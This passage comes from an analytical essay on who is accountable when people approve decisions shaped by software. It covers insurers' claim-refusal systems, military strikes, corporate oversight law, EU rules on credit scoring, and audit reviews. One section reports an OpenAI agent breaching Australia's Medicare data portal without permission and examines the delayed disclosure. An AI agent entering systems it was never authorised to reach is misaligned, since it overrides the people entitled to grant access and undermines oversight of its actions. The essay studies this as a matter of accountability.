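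At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. If the doctors had spent five minutes on each, they would have needed 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months. Alan Muney, the former executive who developed the system, said that reviewing each refusal by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors. Before PxDx, paying a small bill had often cost Cigna less than having someone review it. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim, a saving that depended on nobody reading the files.

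Cigna called the reporting a gross mischaracterisation. It said PxDx matches codes, covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, uses no algorithms or AI, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it examines. Cigna argued that a refusal doesn't deny patients care, because they have already had the treatment, and that a doctor who entered the wrong code can resubmit the claim. It said most patients pay nothing extra, because doctors in its network should not bill them for a refused test. Cigna also said that the savings go to its clients, such as employers, and that its medical directors review claims whose codes don't match.

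Some of this is persuasive, since a wrong code is often just a clerical mistake and the stakes are far lower than in a nursing-home case or an airstrike. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* accepted that insurers refuse claims they should pay, but argued that the vitamin D test at the centre of ProPublica's story was a poor example. The 94% figure is irrelevant, though. Paying a claim automatically doesn't hurt the patient, so a doctor doesn't need to approve it. The complaint was about the other 6%, and the figure doesn't show whether a doctor considered those claims.

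The codes also missed relevant facts in the vitamin D case. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had bone pain, and a $350 blood test confirmed that he lacked vitamin D, but Cigna refused to pay. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. Even a doctor who looked at the records could reach a bad result, and Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal.

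Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary. Cigna argued that a medical director had decided, because its doctors used the software. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this reading because the plan's plain language did not allow Cigna to leave the choice to software and have a doctor merely push "the button".

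On this reasoning, a promise that a doctor will decide requires the doctor to exercise judgment as well as sign. But the court was deciding only whether the case could continue, so it took most of the patients' allegations as true. It also dismissed their claims for the unpaid benefits, and barred three of the six patients from challenging PxDx because Cigna's evidence showed that PxDx had not handled their claims. In its formal answer, Cigna again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". That may matter for public relations, but it would not help much under the plan, because neither a spreadsheet nor an AI model is a medical director.

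By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed 29 October as the date for the patients to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. The court's existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027.

### UnitedHealth and the forecast of a patient's stay

Cigna refused bills for a few hundred dollars, but the lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns older people who need weeks of care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. They are enrolled in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. The insurer has to pay only while the patient needs skilled care every day, so somebody must keep deciding whether the patient still needs it.

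UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict, which compares a patient with similar past patients to forecast, among other things, the length of stay. In a November 2023 lawsuit, patients and their families alleged that UnitedHealth used the program in place of doctors to end coverage. The suit could cover thousands of people in 21 states, according to *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, 2023).

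UnitedHealth denies that it refused coverage without a person judging the case. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company says its roughly 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists judging by its examples, may approve care but not refuse it. They use the forecast from nH Predict to plan for the patient's return home. If a coordinator cannot tell whether care is necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors. The company says only these doctors refuse coverage, after examining the individual patient and without relying on nH Predict.

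They also use it to help set the dates on which they review whether the patient still needs care. UnitedHealth describes this as scheduling, and the coordinator has the final say on the date. But the schedule can affect the result even if every doctor ignores the forecast. Suppose, with invented figures, that each review has a 5% chance of wrongly ending coverage. A patient who has two reviews during a stay then has about a 10% chance of wrongly losing coverage, and one who has four has a chance of nearly 19%. A program that moved reviews earlier or made them more frequent would increase wrongful refusals even if it never recommended a refusal.

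The plaintiffs' best-known claim is that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time. Zachary (2026), in *Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct*, reports this as their allegation, along with a figure of over 80% for refusals of advance approval. In September 2026, social media posts restated the 90% figure as an AI's "90% error rate". In response, Potter (2026), a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, pointed out in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the case was almost three years old.

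The share of appealed refusals that are reversed doesn't show what share of all refusals were wrong. Suppose UnitedHealth refused 1,000 people, 50 appealed and 45 of them won, a reversal rate of 90%. Counting the 45 reversed refusals as wrong and the 5 upheld as right, the error rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 4.5%, if every unappealed refusal was right, to 99.5%, if every one was wrong. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, which makes 90% too high as an estimate for the rest, but someone who is very ill may not appeal even a plainly wrong decision. A patient may also win because a doctor sent in new records, and the first decision could have been reasonable without them.

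The figure counts overturned refusals, so it doesn't measure how accurately nH Predict forecasts how long people will stay in care. Still, a company that loses nine appeals in ten has good reason to re-examine the refusals nobody appealed. Independent doctors could take a random sample of a few hundred and decide each case again, using only the records available on the day of the refusal.

A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). But naviHealth and its program arrived together, in July 2019, and the doctors, training and targets may have changed at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the increase alone which change was responsible.

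That order, from March 2026, required UnitedHealth to produce documents going back to January 2017 about how the program works, what its makers hoped to gain, and whether they designed it to replace doctors' judgment. The company must also hand over its AI review board's records on the program and the performance evaluations and pay records of the coordinators and medical directors, but not the source code. The court did not rule on whether the program decides coverage.

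The court also refused the plaintiffs' request for documents about rehabilitation hospitals and long-term hospitals, because UnitedHealth does not use nH Predict there. The ruling is understandable on grounds of relevance, but those hospitals would have made a useful comparison. If coverage denials had risen just as steeply there, something other than the program was probably the cause.

Federal Medicare law overrides most of the original claims, leaving a contract claim much like the one against Cigna. UnitedHealth promised in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The plaintiffs propose, as one measure of their loss, how much they overpaid for insurance that did not meet this promise, according to the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). On that theory, a customer has lost something when no doctor judges the case, even if the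 refusal was correct. UnitedHealth is contesting this theory. Under the timetable in Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs' request to represent the whole group is due on 31 December 2026, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

### Laws that require a clinician to decide

Some states now set rules in law for who can refuse care as medically unnecessary, rather than leaving this to the wording of a health plan. California's health code already allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to refuse care on those grounds. An amendment in force since January 2025 adds that an AI tool may not itself refuse, delay or change care on those grounds. Texas passed a similar ban in 2025. Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such refusal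 individually, exercise independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

Arizona's wording addresses the problem most directly. A doctor who signs 50 refusals in 10 seconds has not reviewed them individually. The law is less clear about a doctor who opens each file for 40 seconds and always agrees with the software, because it sets no minimum time and no test of independence. Maryland's insurance regulator took a similar position under an older law, telling ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping the output" would find it difficult to comply.

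State laws also do not cover many patients, because they generally do not bind Medicare Advantage plans or the health plans that large employers fund themselves. They would not have helped the people suing UnitedHealth, whose claims involve Medicare Advantage. Federal rules do require a physician or another suitable professional to review any refusal a Medicare Advantage plan makes on medical grounds. UnitedHealth says its doctors do this, so the dispute is about what happened in practice.

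### An AI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's universal public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

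The question of who authorised an AI agent's action can have several answers. Somebody set the task, and somebody decided which systems the agent could reach. Neither could give permission to enter the portal, because only the Australian authorities could do that. At GMAC and Cigna, an approver signed without judging the case, whereas the Australian authorities did not know there was anything to approve.

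Who was at fault for the delay depends on when people at OpenAI learned of the breach, which the dates alone don't show. If they knew in June, somebody decided to wait and can explain why. If they found out only in September, the agent's logs may have gone unread, like Knight's 97 emails, and whoever arranged the monitoring is at fault. An inquiry could distinguish these cases by establishing four dates: when a log first recorded the breach, when a person first read that entry, when senior managers heard, and when OpenAI contacted the government.

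Australia's data-breach rules may also leave a gap. They place the duty to notify mainly on the organisation that holds the personal information, which may not notice when another company's agent gets into its system. The company whose agent did it is in a better position to know.

### Absent, rushed or uninformed

These failures need different remedies.

| Case | Where the person was | What would show real judgment |
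|---|---|---|
| GMAC's affidavits | Present but rushed, and uninformed because he did not read the files | Files opened before the signature, and affidavits sent back for correction |
| Knight's orders | Absent from each trade; uninformed once the trouble began | A second technician's check of all eight servers, and a test of the old code |
| Cigna's refusals | Present but uninformed, by ProPublica's account | Patient records opened, and mismatched claims that a doctor decided to pay |
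| UnitedHealth's refusals | Disputed | Similar patients getting similar decisions when their forecasts differ |
| The Medicare portal | Absent: nobody entitled to admit the agent had agreed to | A request for access, or an instruction that told the agent to stop and ask |

More time would have let Stephan read the files. It would have done little for Cigna's doctors unless the system also showed them patient records. Having a person approve each of Knight's trades would have been useless, and a firm that relied on this would have been worse off than one with an automatic cut-off.

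The UnitedHealth dispute is the hardest to settle from individual files, because a doctor can write a careful explanation for a decision that was in effect already determined by the forecast. Patterns across many patients are better evidence. If coverage ends on or just after the predicted day much more often than the patients' medical progress would explain, the forecast is influencing the decisions. If two groups of patients have similar records but forecasts of 14 and 20 days, and their coverage ends at about the same time, the forecast probably has little influence.

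Staffing gives a rougher check on whether doctors reviewed each case. If 122 medical directors each work 1,800 hours a year and spend half an hour on a case, they can review about 439,000 cases a year. UnitedHealth has agreed to disclose how many notices of non-coverage it issued. Some of those notices will record the ordinary end of a stay, so an investigator would first have to separate them from contested refusals. If the refusals alone far outnumbered the cases the doctors had time to review, the company could not have given each patient the individual review it describes.

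Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. A doctor who is scored on speed but not on catching wrong refusals has a reason to sign off on refusals without reading the cases, and an employer that tracks only speed will not find out which doctors are reading them.

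## Whether courts, regulators and auditors have reached the people who signed

Cigna's doctors would have had a stronger reason to open patients' files if doctors who signed refusals without reading them regularly lost their licences. The view that existing rules are enough depends on signers expecting such penalties. In the earlier formula, checking is worth *d* × *L* to the person who signs, where *d* is how much it lowers the chance of a punishable mistake and *L* is the loss that person suffers from such a mistake. This assumes that every punishable mistake is punished. If courts and superiors punish only a share *p* of them, checking is worth *p* × *d* × *L*, and doubling the maximum sentence achieves very little when *p* is close to zero.

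Few of the cases that give some idea of *p* involved AI. Most involved people who had relied on subordinates, colleagues or suppliers, and someone who relied on software could use many of the same defences.

### Bemba and "necessary and reasonable measures"

In October 2002, the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba sent the armed movement he led into the Central African Republic to help its president fight a rebellion. His troops murdered and raped civilians and looted their property. In 2016 the International Criminal Court (ICC) convicted him under Article 28, its first conviction for command responsibility, and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. On appeal, the ICC (2018) reversed the conviction by three votes to two.

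Bemba had taken some measures against the crimes, including an inquiry that led to the trial of seven soldiers for looting minor items and small sums. The trial judges thought these measures grossly inadequate and listed others he could have taken, such as training and supervising his troops, investigating properly, and keeping soldiers away from civilians.

The appeals majority objected that anyone can draw up such a list with hindsight. Judges must identify specific steps that were open to the commander at the time and that a reasonably diligent commander would have taken. Commanders may weigh costs against benefits and choose the least disruptive measure they can reasonably expect to work. They are not to blame for failing to do what they "had no power to do". The majority also thought the trial judges had underestimated how hard it was for Bemba to investigate troops in a foreign country.

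The two dissenting judges would have upheld Bemba's conviction (ICC, 2018). According to the ICC's *Summary of the Appeal Judgment* (2018), they pointed out that he had not named any investigation that he tried to carry out and found impossible. This is a good objection, because a commander who never tried to investigate has little evidence that he couldn't. The acquittal also depended partly on how prosecutors had drafted the charges, so it is weak evidence that Article 28 can't work.

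Its reasoning would still help a commander whose staff relied on targeting software. A prosecutor would have to name a specific step, such as blocking every target that staff had not rechecked within a year, and show that the commander could have ordered it and that a reasonable commander would have accepted the delay. A general argument that the commander should have supervised the software better would not be enough. The prosecutor would also first have to prove that a subordinate committed an underlying crime.

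The majority also said that a commander answers for the defects of an independent inquiry only if the defects are serious and the commander knew about them and had both the authority and the practical means to correct them. If judges treated an office that vets targeting software the same way, a commander would be fairly safe as long as nobody reported that the vetting was poor. Testers could remove that protection by sending their results to a named commander in writing.

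### Discipline after Kunduz, none after Kabul

Armies can discipline people without proving a crime. On 3 October 2015, an American gunship fired on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The intended target was an insurgent-controlled site about 400 metres away. US Central Command (CENTCOM, 2016) reported that nobody in the aircraft or on the ground knew they were attacking a hospital. It blamed human errors compounded by process and equipment failures, and said fatigue and the pace of operations had contributed.

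The American commander in Afghanistan concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. But the investigators did not call this a war crime, a label CENTCOM said is typically reserved for intentional acts. The military disciplined 16 people and charged none. One officer lost his command and had to leave Afghanistan, seven people received letters of reprimand, six went to counselling and two to retraining, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon disciplines 16 for deadly attack on Doctors Without Borders hospital* (2016).

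Texas Public Radio (2016) reported that Doctors Without Borders called these punishments "out of proportion" to the destruction and thought they would deter nobody. The punishments were not trivial, since a reprimand can end an officer's career. But CENTCOM withheld the names, so the families could not find out who had been punished for what. CENTCOM also had the list of protected sites loaded into aircraft before take-off, so that crews would depend less on messages sent during a flight. This change probably protects more hospitals than an extra reprimand would.

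Nobody was punished for the drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine members of his family. Staff in Qatar had studied video for eight hours and concluded that Ahmadi was helping to plan an attack on American troops, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *No Accountability for Kabul Airstrike That Killed 10 Civilians, Pentagon Says*. The Air Force's inspector general found no violation of the law, but he found that confirmation bias had contributed to the mistake, partly because a bomber had killed 13 American service members at the airport three days earlier.

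Two four-star commanders then reviewed his report. In a Pentagon briefing that December, the press secretary, John Kirby, said that their recommendations dealt with procedure. Neither commander had recommended punishing anyone or advised against it. The secretary of defense accepted the recommendations and ordered no discipline himself. Kirby attributed the strike to a breakdown in process, not to negligence, misconduct or poor leadership.

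In both cases the people involved believed they were attacking a legitimate target, but only the investigators of the Kunduz strike found that somebody had broken rules. The conduct there may have been worse, but the comparison also suggests that loose procedures protect the people who follow them. For example, failing to argue that the man in the video might be an aid worker is a violation only if a rule requires somebody to do so.

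In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler takes a stricter view of command. The US Navy relieves a captain after a negligent collision even if she was asleep in her cabin, and Filler argues that the same logic applies to commanders who use AI. The Pentagon did not apply this rule after the Kabul strike, though it may be a good one. Mistakes made with targeting software could easily be treated as breakdowns in process too, because many people contribute to them and each can have a plausible reason for trusting the others. Written limits, such as a maximum age for the data behind a target, would give investigators a standard to test decisions against. The Pentagon's unpublished inquiry into the Minab school strike will be an early indication of whether it follows the Navy's example or its own after Kabul.

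### Blue Bell, Boeing and McDonald's

In Delaware, shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing in their oversight duty, and any money they win normally goes to the company. For decades such claims almost always failed, but several then got past the first stage.

| Case | What shareholders alleged | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) | The board of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had no system for monitoring food safety before contaminated products killed three people | The claim against the directors could continue |
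| Boeing (2021) | The board failed to oversee aircraft safety before two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people | The claim against the directors could continue, but not the claims against the officers |
| McDonald's, January 2023 | The head of human resources ignored signs of sexual harassment and harassed employees himself | The claim against the officer could continue |
| McDonald's, March 2023 | The directors failed to respond to the same problem | The judge dismissed the claim |

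The Delaware Supreme Court held that Blue Bell's nominal compliance with federal food regulations did not imply that its board had a system for monitoring safety (*Bad Faith Monitoring on Food Safety Issues*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019). A bank's directors therefore could not assume that a compliance certificate for their credit model would be enough. But they might not have to do much more. The law firm WilmerHale's *Sounding the Bell for Proactive Risk Oversight* (2019) notes that Delaware judges do not examine afterwards how effective a board's system was. Directors who made a good-faith effort to obtain regular reports on the model would probably avoid liability even if the reports omitted the error rate.

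Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery held in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) that corporate officers, including those who run departments, must make a good-faith effort to set up reporting systems and to address or pass on warning signs. An officer who receives credible information that the company is breaking the law cannot ignore it because it concerns another department. But officers are liable only if they act in bad faith, for example by consciously ignoring a warning, and gross negligence is not enough.

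A shareholder could use this test against a head of claims who reads that patients win nine appeals in ten and does nothing. It would be harder to use against one who never opened the report. Knight Capital's employees generally did not read the 97 emails about their faulty router, so it would be difficult to show that they consciously ignored the warnings. A habit of avoiding bad news might be evidence of bad faith, but the shareholder would have to prove the habit.

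About five weeks after that ruling, Laster dismissed the claim against the McDonald's directors because the shareholders had not adequately alleged bad faith, according to JD Supra. Such a dismissal can also endanger a claim against an officer, because shareholders generally have to let the board decide whether the company should sue unless they can show that too many directors are compromised.

No judge found in these rulings that a director or officer had breached the duty. At this stage judges assume that the shareholders' allegations are true, and companies often settle before a trial. The Boeing case settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid. Lieff Cabraser, a plaintiffs' law firm, describes it as the largest cash settlement of an oversight claim in a Delaware court. For a director, then, *L* was mostly embarrassment and time with lawyers, though the insurers may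 ask harder questions before they sell the next policy.

### A chief executive, a technology chief and three lawyers

Prosecutors have to prove more than shareholders do. Richard Scrushy, the founder and chief executive of the American hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried on charges of falsely certifying accounts under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The accounts overstated earnings by about $2.7 billion. All five of HealthSouth's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified that Scrushy had known. He said they had deceived him, and in June 2005 an Alabama jury acquitted him on every count.

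Nobody disputed that Scrushy had signed, so the criminal trial was about what he knew. A chief executive who relied on AI-drafted accounts could offer a simpler defence, since there might be no finance chief to testify that the chief executive took part in the fraud. After Scrushy's acquittal, a judge in a civil suit, which requires less proof, ordered him in 2009 to pay nearly $2.9 billion over the same fraud.

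British regulators can penalise a senior manager without proving that the manager knew about a problem. In April 2018 TSB, a bank, moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system run by a sister company. The system failed, and many customers could not get into their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised the sister company properly, including getting enough assurance that the company was ready.

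Abarca's case is probably the closest corporate precedent for an executive who buys an AI system. The regulator fined him personally for relying too readily on a supplier months before anything went wrong, when he still had time to ask for better evidence. He had not built the technology, and the regulator did not accuse him of dishonesty. His fine was about one six-hundredth of the £48.65 million that regulators had already fined TSB. British regulators have fined few senior managers in this way, so other executives may still consider the risk small.

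Cases of people signing AI-drafted work are most common among lawyers. Under American federal court rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its contents rest on a reasonable inquiry. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a lawyer used his firm's AI tool to add precedents to a motion, and eight of the nine cases the motion cited did not exist. The judge fined him $3,000 and removed him from the case, and fined two colleagues $1,000 each because their signatures were on the motion although they had not read it.

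The existing rule worked here as its supporters say it should. But a lawyer can find out whether a case exists in a minute or two, so *d* is close to 1, and opposing lawyers have every reason to check too, which keeps *p* high. An officer with ninety seconds to approve a target has no such check, and the people on the other side cannot file an objection.

### When a score counts as the decision

These cases all start with the person who held formal authority, but European data protection law can start with the software. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, was decided by the CJEU, the European Union's highest court. It concerned a woman, OQ, who had failed to get a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It told her her score and outlined how it calculates scores, but withheld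 the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, but it was less clear that a score could count as a decision, since a bank, not SCHUFA, refused the loan (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

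The court held that the score is itself the decision when the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led to refusal in almost all cases. The court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the credit agency could avoid the rules by describing its score as preparation. The customer would then be unable to get an explanation, because the agency would not owe one and the bank would not know how the score worked.

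This is close to a legal version of Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. The bank keeps the formal authority to refuse a loan, but the duties that come with an automated decision fall on the agency whose score effectively decides the outcome. SCHUFA may produce such scores only if an exception applies, such as a national law that authorises them and protects the customer. Those protections must include the right to have a person intervene and to contest the result.

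How strongly a bank relies on a score is a question of fact. As with approval rates, a high rate of agreement between loan officers and the score can't settle it, because officers who read the applicants' bank statements might reach the same conclusions on their own. A court could instead look at applicants whose scores were low because of a known error, such as somebody else's unpaid debt. If officers refused those applicants despite having the correct records, the score determined their decisions.

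Two weeks later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the reasoning to software that the public employment service had planned to use to sort jobseekers by their chances of finding work. Counsellors would have had the final say, but the court held that this did not settle the matter and sent the case back for a finding on how far the software's result would determine what the counsellors did. The ruling usefully extends the reasoning to a case where the person approving the result would have worked for the organisation using the software.

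In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The EU court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data, and that a complicated formula was not enough. If the credit agency claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or judge, who decides how much the customer may see.

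These rulings give a refused borrower someone to question, but they do not make a particular manager liable. They also do not apply to military targeting, which is outside the regulation's scope.

### What a record of judgment must contain

An applicant, a shareholder or a prosecutor who wants to show how much an approver relied on software needs records. Gaps in those records could hurt a director early in a civil suit but help a commander in a criminal trial. In the Boeing case, the judge let the claim against the directors go ahead partly because of the company's own documents (Potter Anderson, *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*). She reasoned that if helpful information did not appear in them, it was fair to infer that it did not exist (quoted in Weil, 2021). In Bemba, the judges held that an accused commander does not have to prove that his measures were sufficient.

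Filler distinguishes traceability, the technical ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output, from accountability, which requires a person who must answer for the consequences. Even a complete log therefore provides traceability but not accountability. On this view, an audit trail supplies the evidence for holding a commander to account and does not excuse the commander. Filler adds that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, and that AI may leave a better record than people do of the information considered and the options rejected.

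Logs can show what the software processed, but they reveal less about the approver. A log can establish that a warning was on the screen, but not that anybody thought about it. In *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, Hill (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Huddersfield, similarly argues that a record can identify who signed without explaining what grounds that person accepted. Hill argues that real authorisation requires access to the relevant uncertainty and an effective chance to change, limit or refuse the action.

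Hill is mainly concerned with caveats that disappear as analysis is passed up to executives. An analyst may state moderate confidence that an option is best if demand stays high and a certain supplier remains available. After a few summaries, each of which may have been reasonable, the executive reads that analysis has identified the best option. If each of four summaries has an 80% chance of keeping a caveat, it reaches the executive only 41% of the time (0.8^4). Hill's theory is untested, and people lost caveats long before AI, but software can add more summaries and make each one read more smoothly.

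A useful record would therefore include the original caveats as well as the final briefing. Several other entries would help an outsider tell whether the person who signed exercised judgment or just clicked to approve, though each has a weakness.

| What to record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The exact screen, with the software version, the age of the data and any warnings | What the approver could have known | Whether the approver read it |
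| Time spent, pages opened and the number of cases waiting | Whether a proper review was possible | Whether the approver was thinking or at lunch |
| The approver's provisional view before seeing the recommendation | Whether the recommendation changed it | Whether that first view was a guess |
| The alternatives on offer, and those the software ranked lower | How much choice there was | Options that the software never produced |
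| The approver's reasons, written before the outcome is known | Which grounds the approver accepted | Whether another AI wrote them |
| Earlier refusals and what happened to the people who refused | Whether the power to refuse was real | Whether the rare refusals reflect fear or good recommendations |

Organisations are least likely to keep the records in the last row. Suppose two officers each refused one target in fifty, and one of them received a poor performance review for slowing the operation down. Both had the same button for refusing a target, but other officers will have learned that pressing it can lead to a poor review. An investigator would have to combine the software's logs with personnel records and interviews to discover this.

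Logging can also lead investigators to blame the wrong person. Software records every click an approver makes, but the decision to lower a threshold or double the number of targets may have happened in a meeting without minutes. Investigators who work from the logs will then see that an officer spent only eight seconds on a target, but learn very little about who allowed so little time. The record should include who set the threshold, the deadline and the workload, and who accepted the test results.

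Hill suggests that if approvers can't get an adequate account of the grounds for a decision, reducing its scope or making it easier to reverse may be better than requiring more documents. For example, a bank could let software approve small loans but not refuse them. An army can't reverse a strike, but it could exclude the kinds of target that its officers can't check.

### What auditors ask about a review

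Financial auditors have dealt for years with managers who sign off without a real review. In a 2013 alert, staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of American listed companies, warned that a sign-off by itself provides little or no evidence that a manager's review works. An auditor also has to find out what the manager compared the figure with, how large a difference would prompt questions, and what happened when a difference that large appeared.

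These questions also apply when AI produces the figure. The manufacturer from the beginning has to estimate how much of what its customers owe will never be paid. Suppose software proposes $40 million, and an error of $5 million would mislead investors. A controller who compares the proposal with an independent estimate and investigates any gap above $2 million has a control that might catch such an error. If the controller investigates only gaps above $20 million, an auditor should not rely on the review, no matter how many people signed it. If the second estimate comes from the same software, it isn't independent, and the controller has nothing to check the proposal against.

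In 2024 the Board's staff asked audit firms and companies about generative AI. The firms said that people remained responsible for work done with it, and that supervisors had to review that work as carefully as any other. This restates the rule that whoever signs is responsible. A careful auditor would also want to see drafts that supervisors had rejected, as evidence that they were reviewing the work. In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council, the British audit regulator, published a review of how the country's six largest audit firms approve automated tools, including AI. It found that the firms generally did not monitor how the tools affected the quality of their audits. They recorded which tools their staff could use, but not whether the staff were catching the tools' mistakes.
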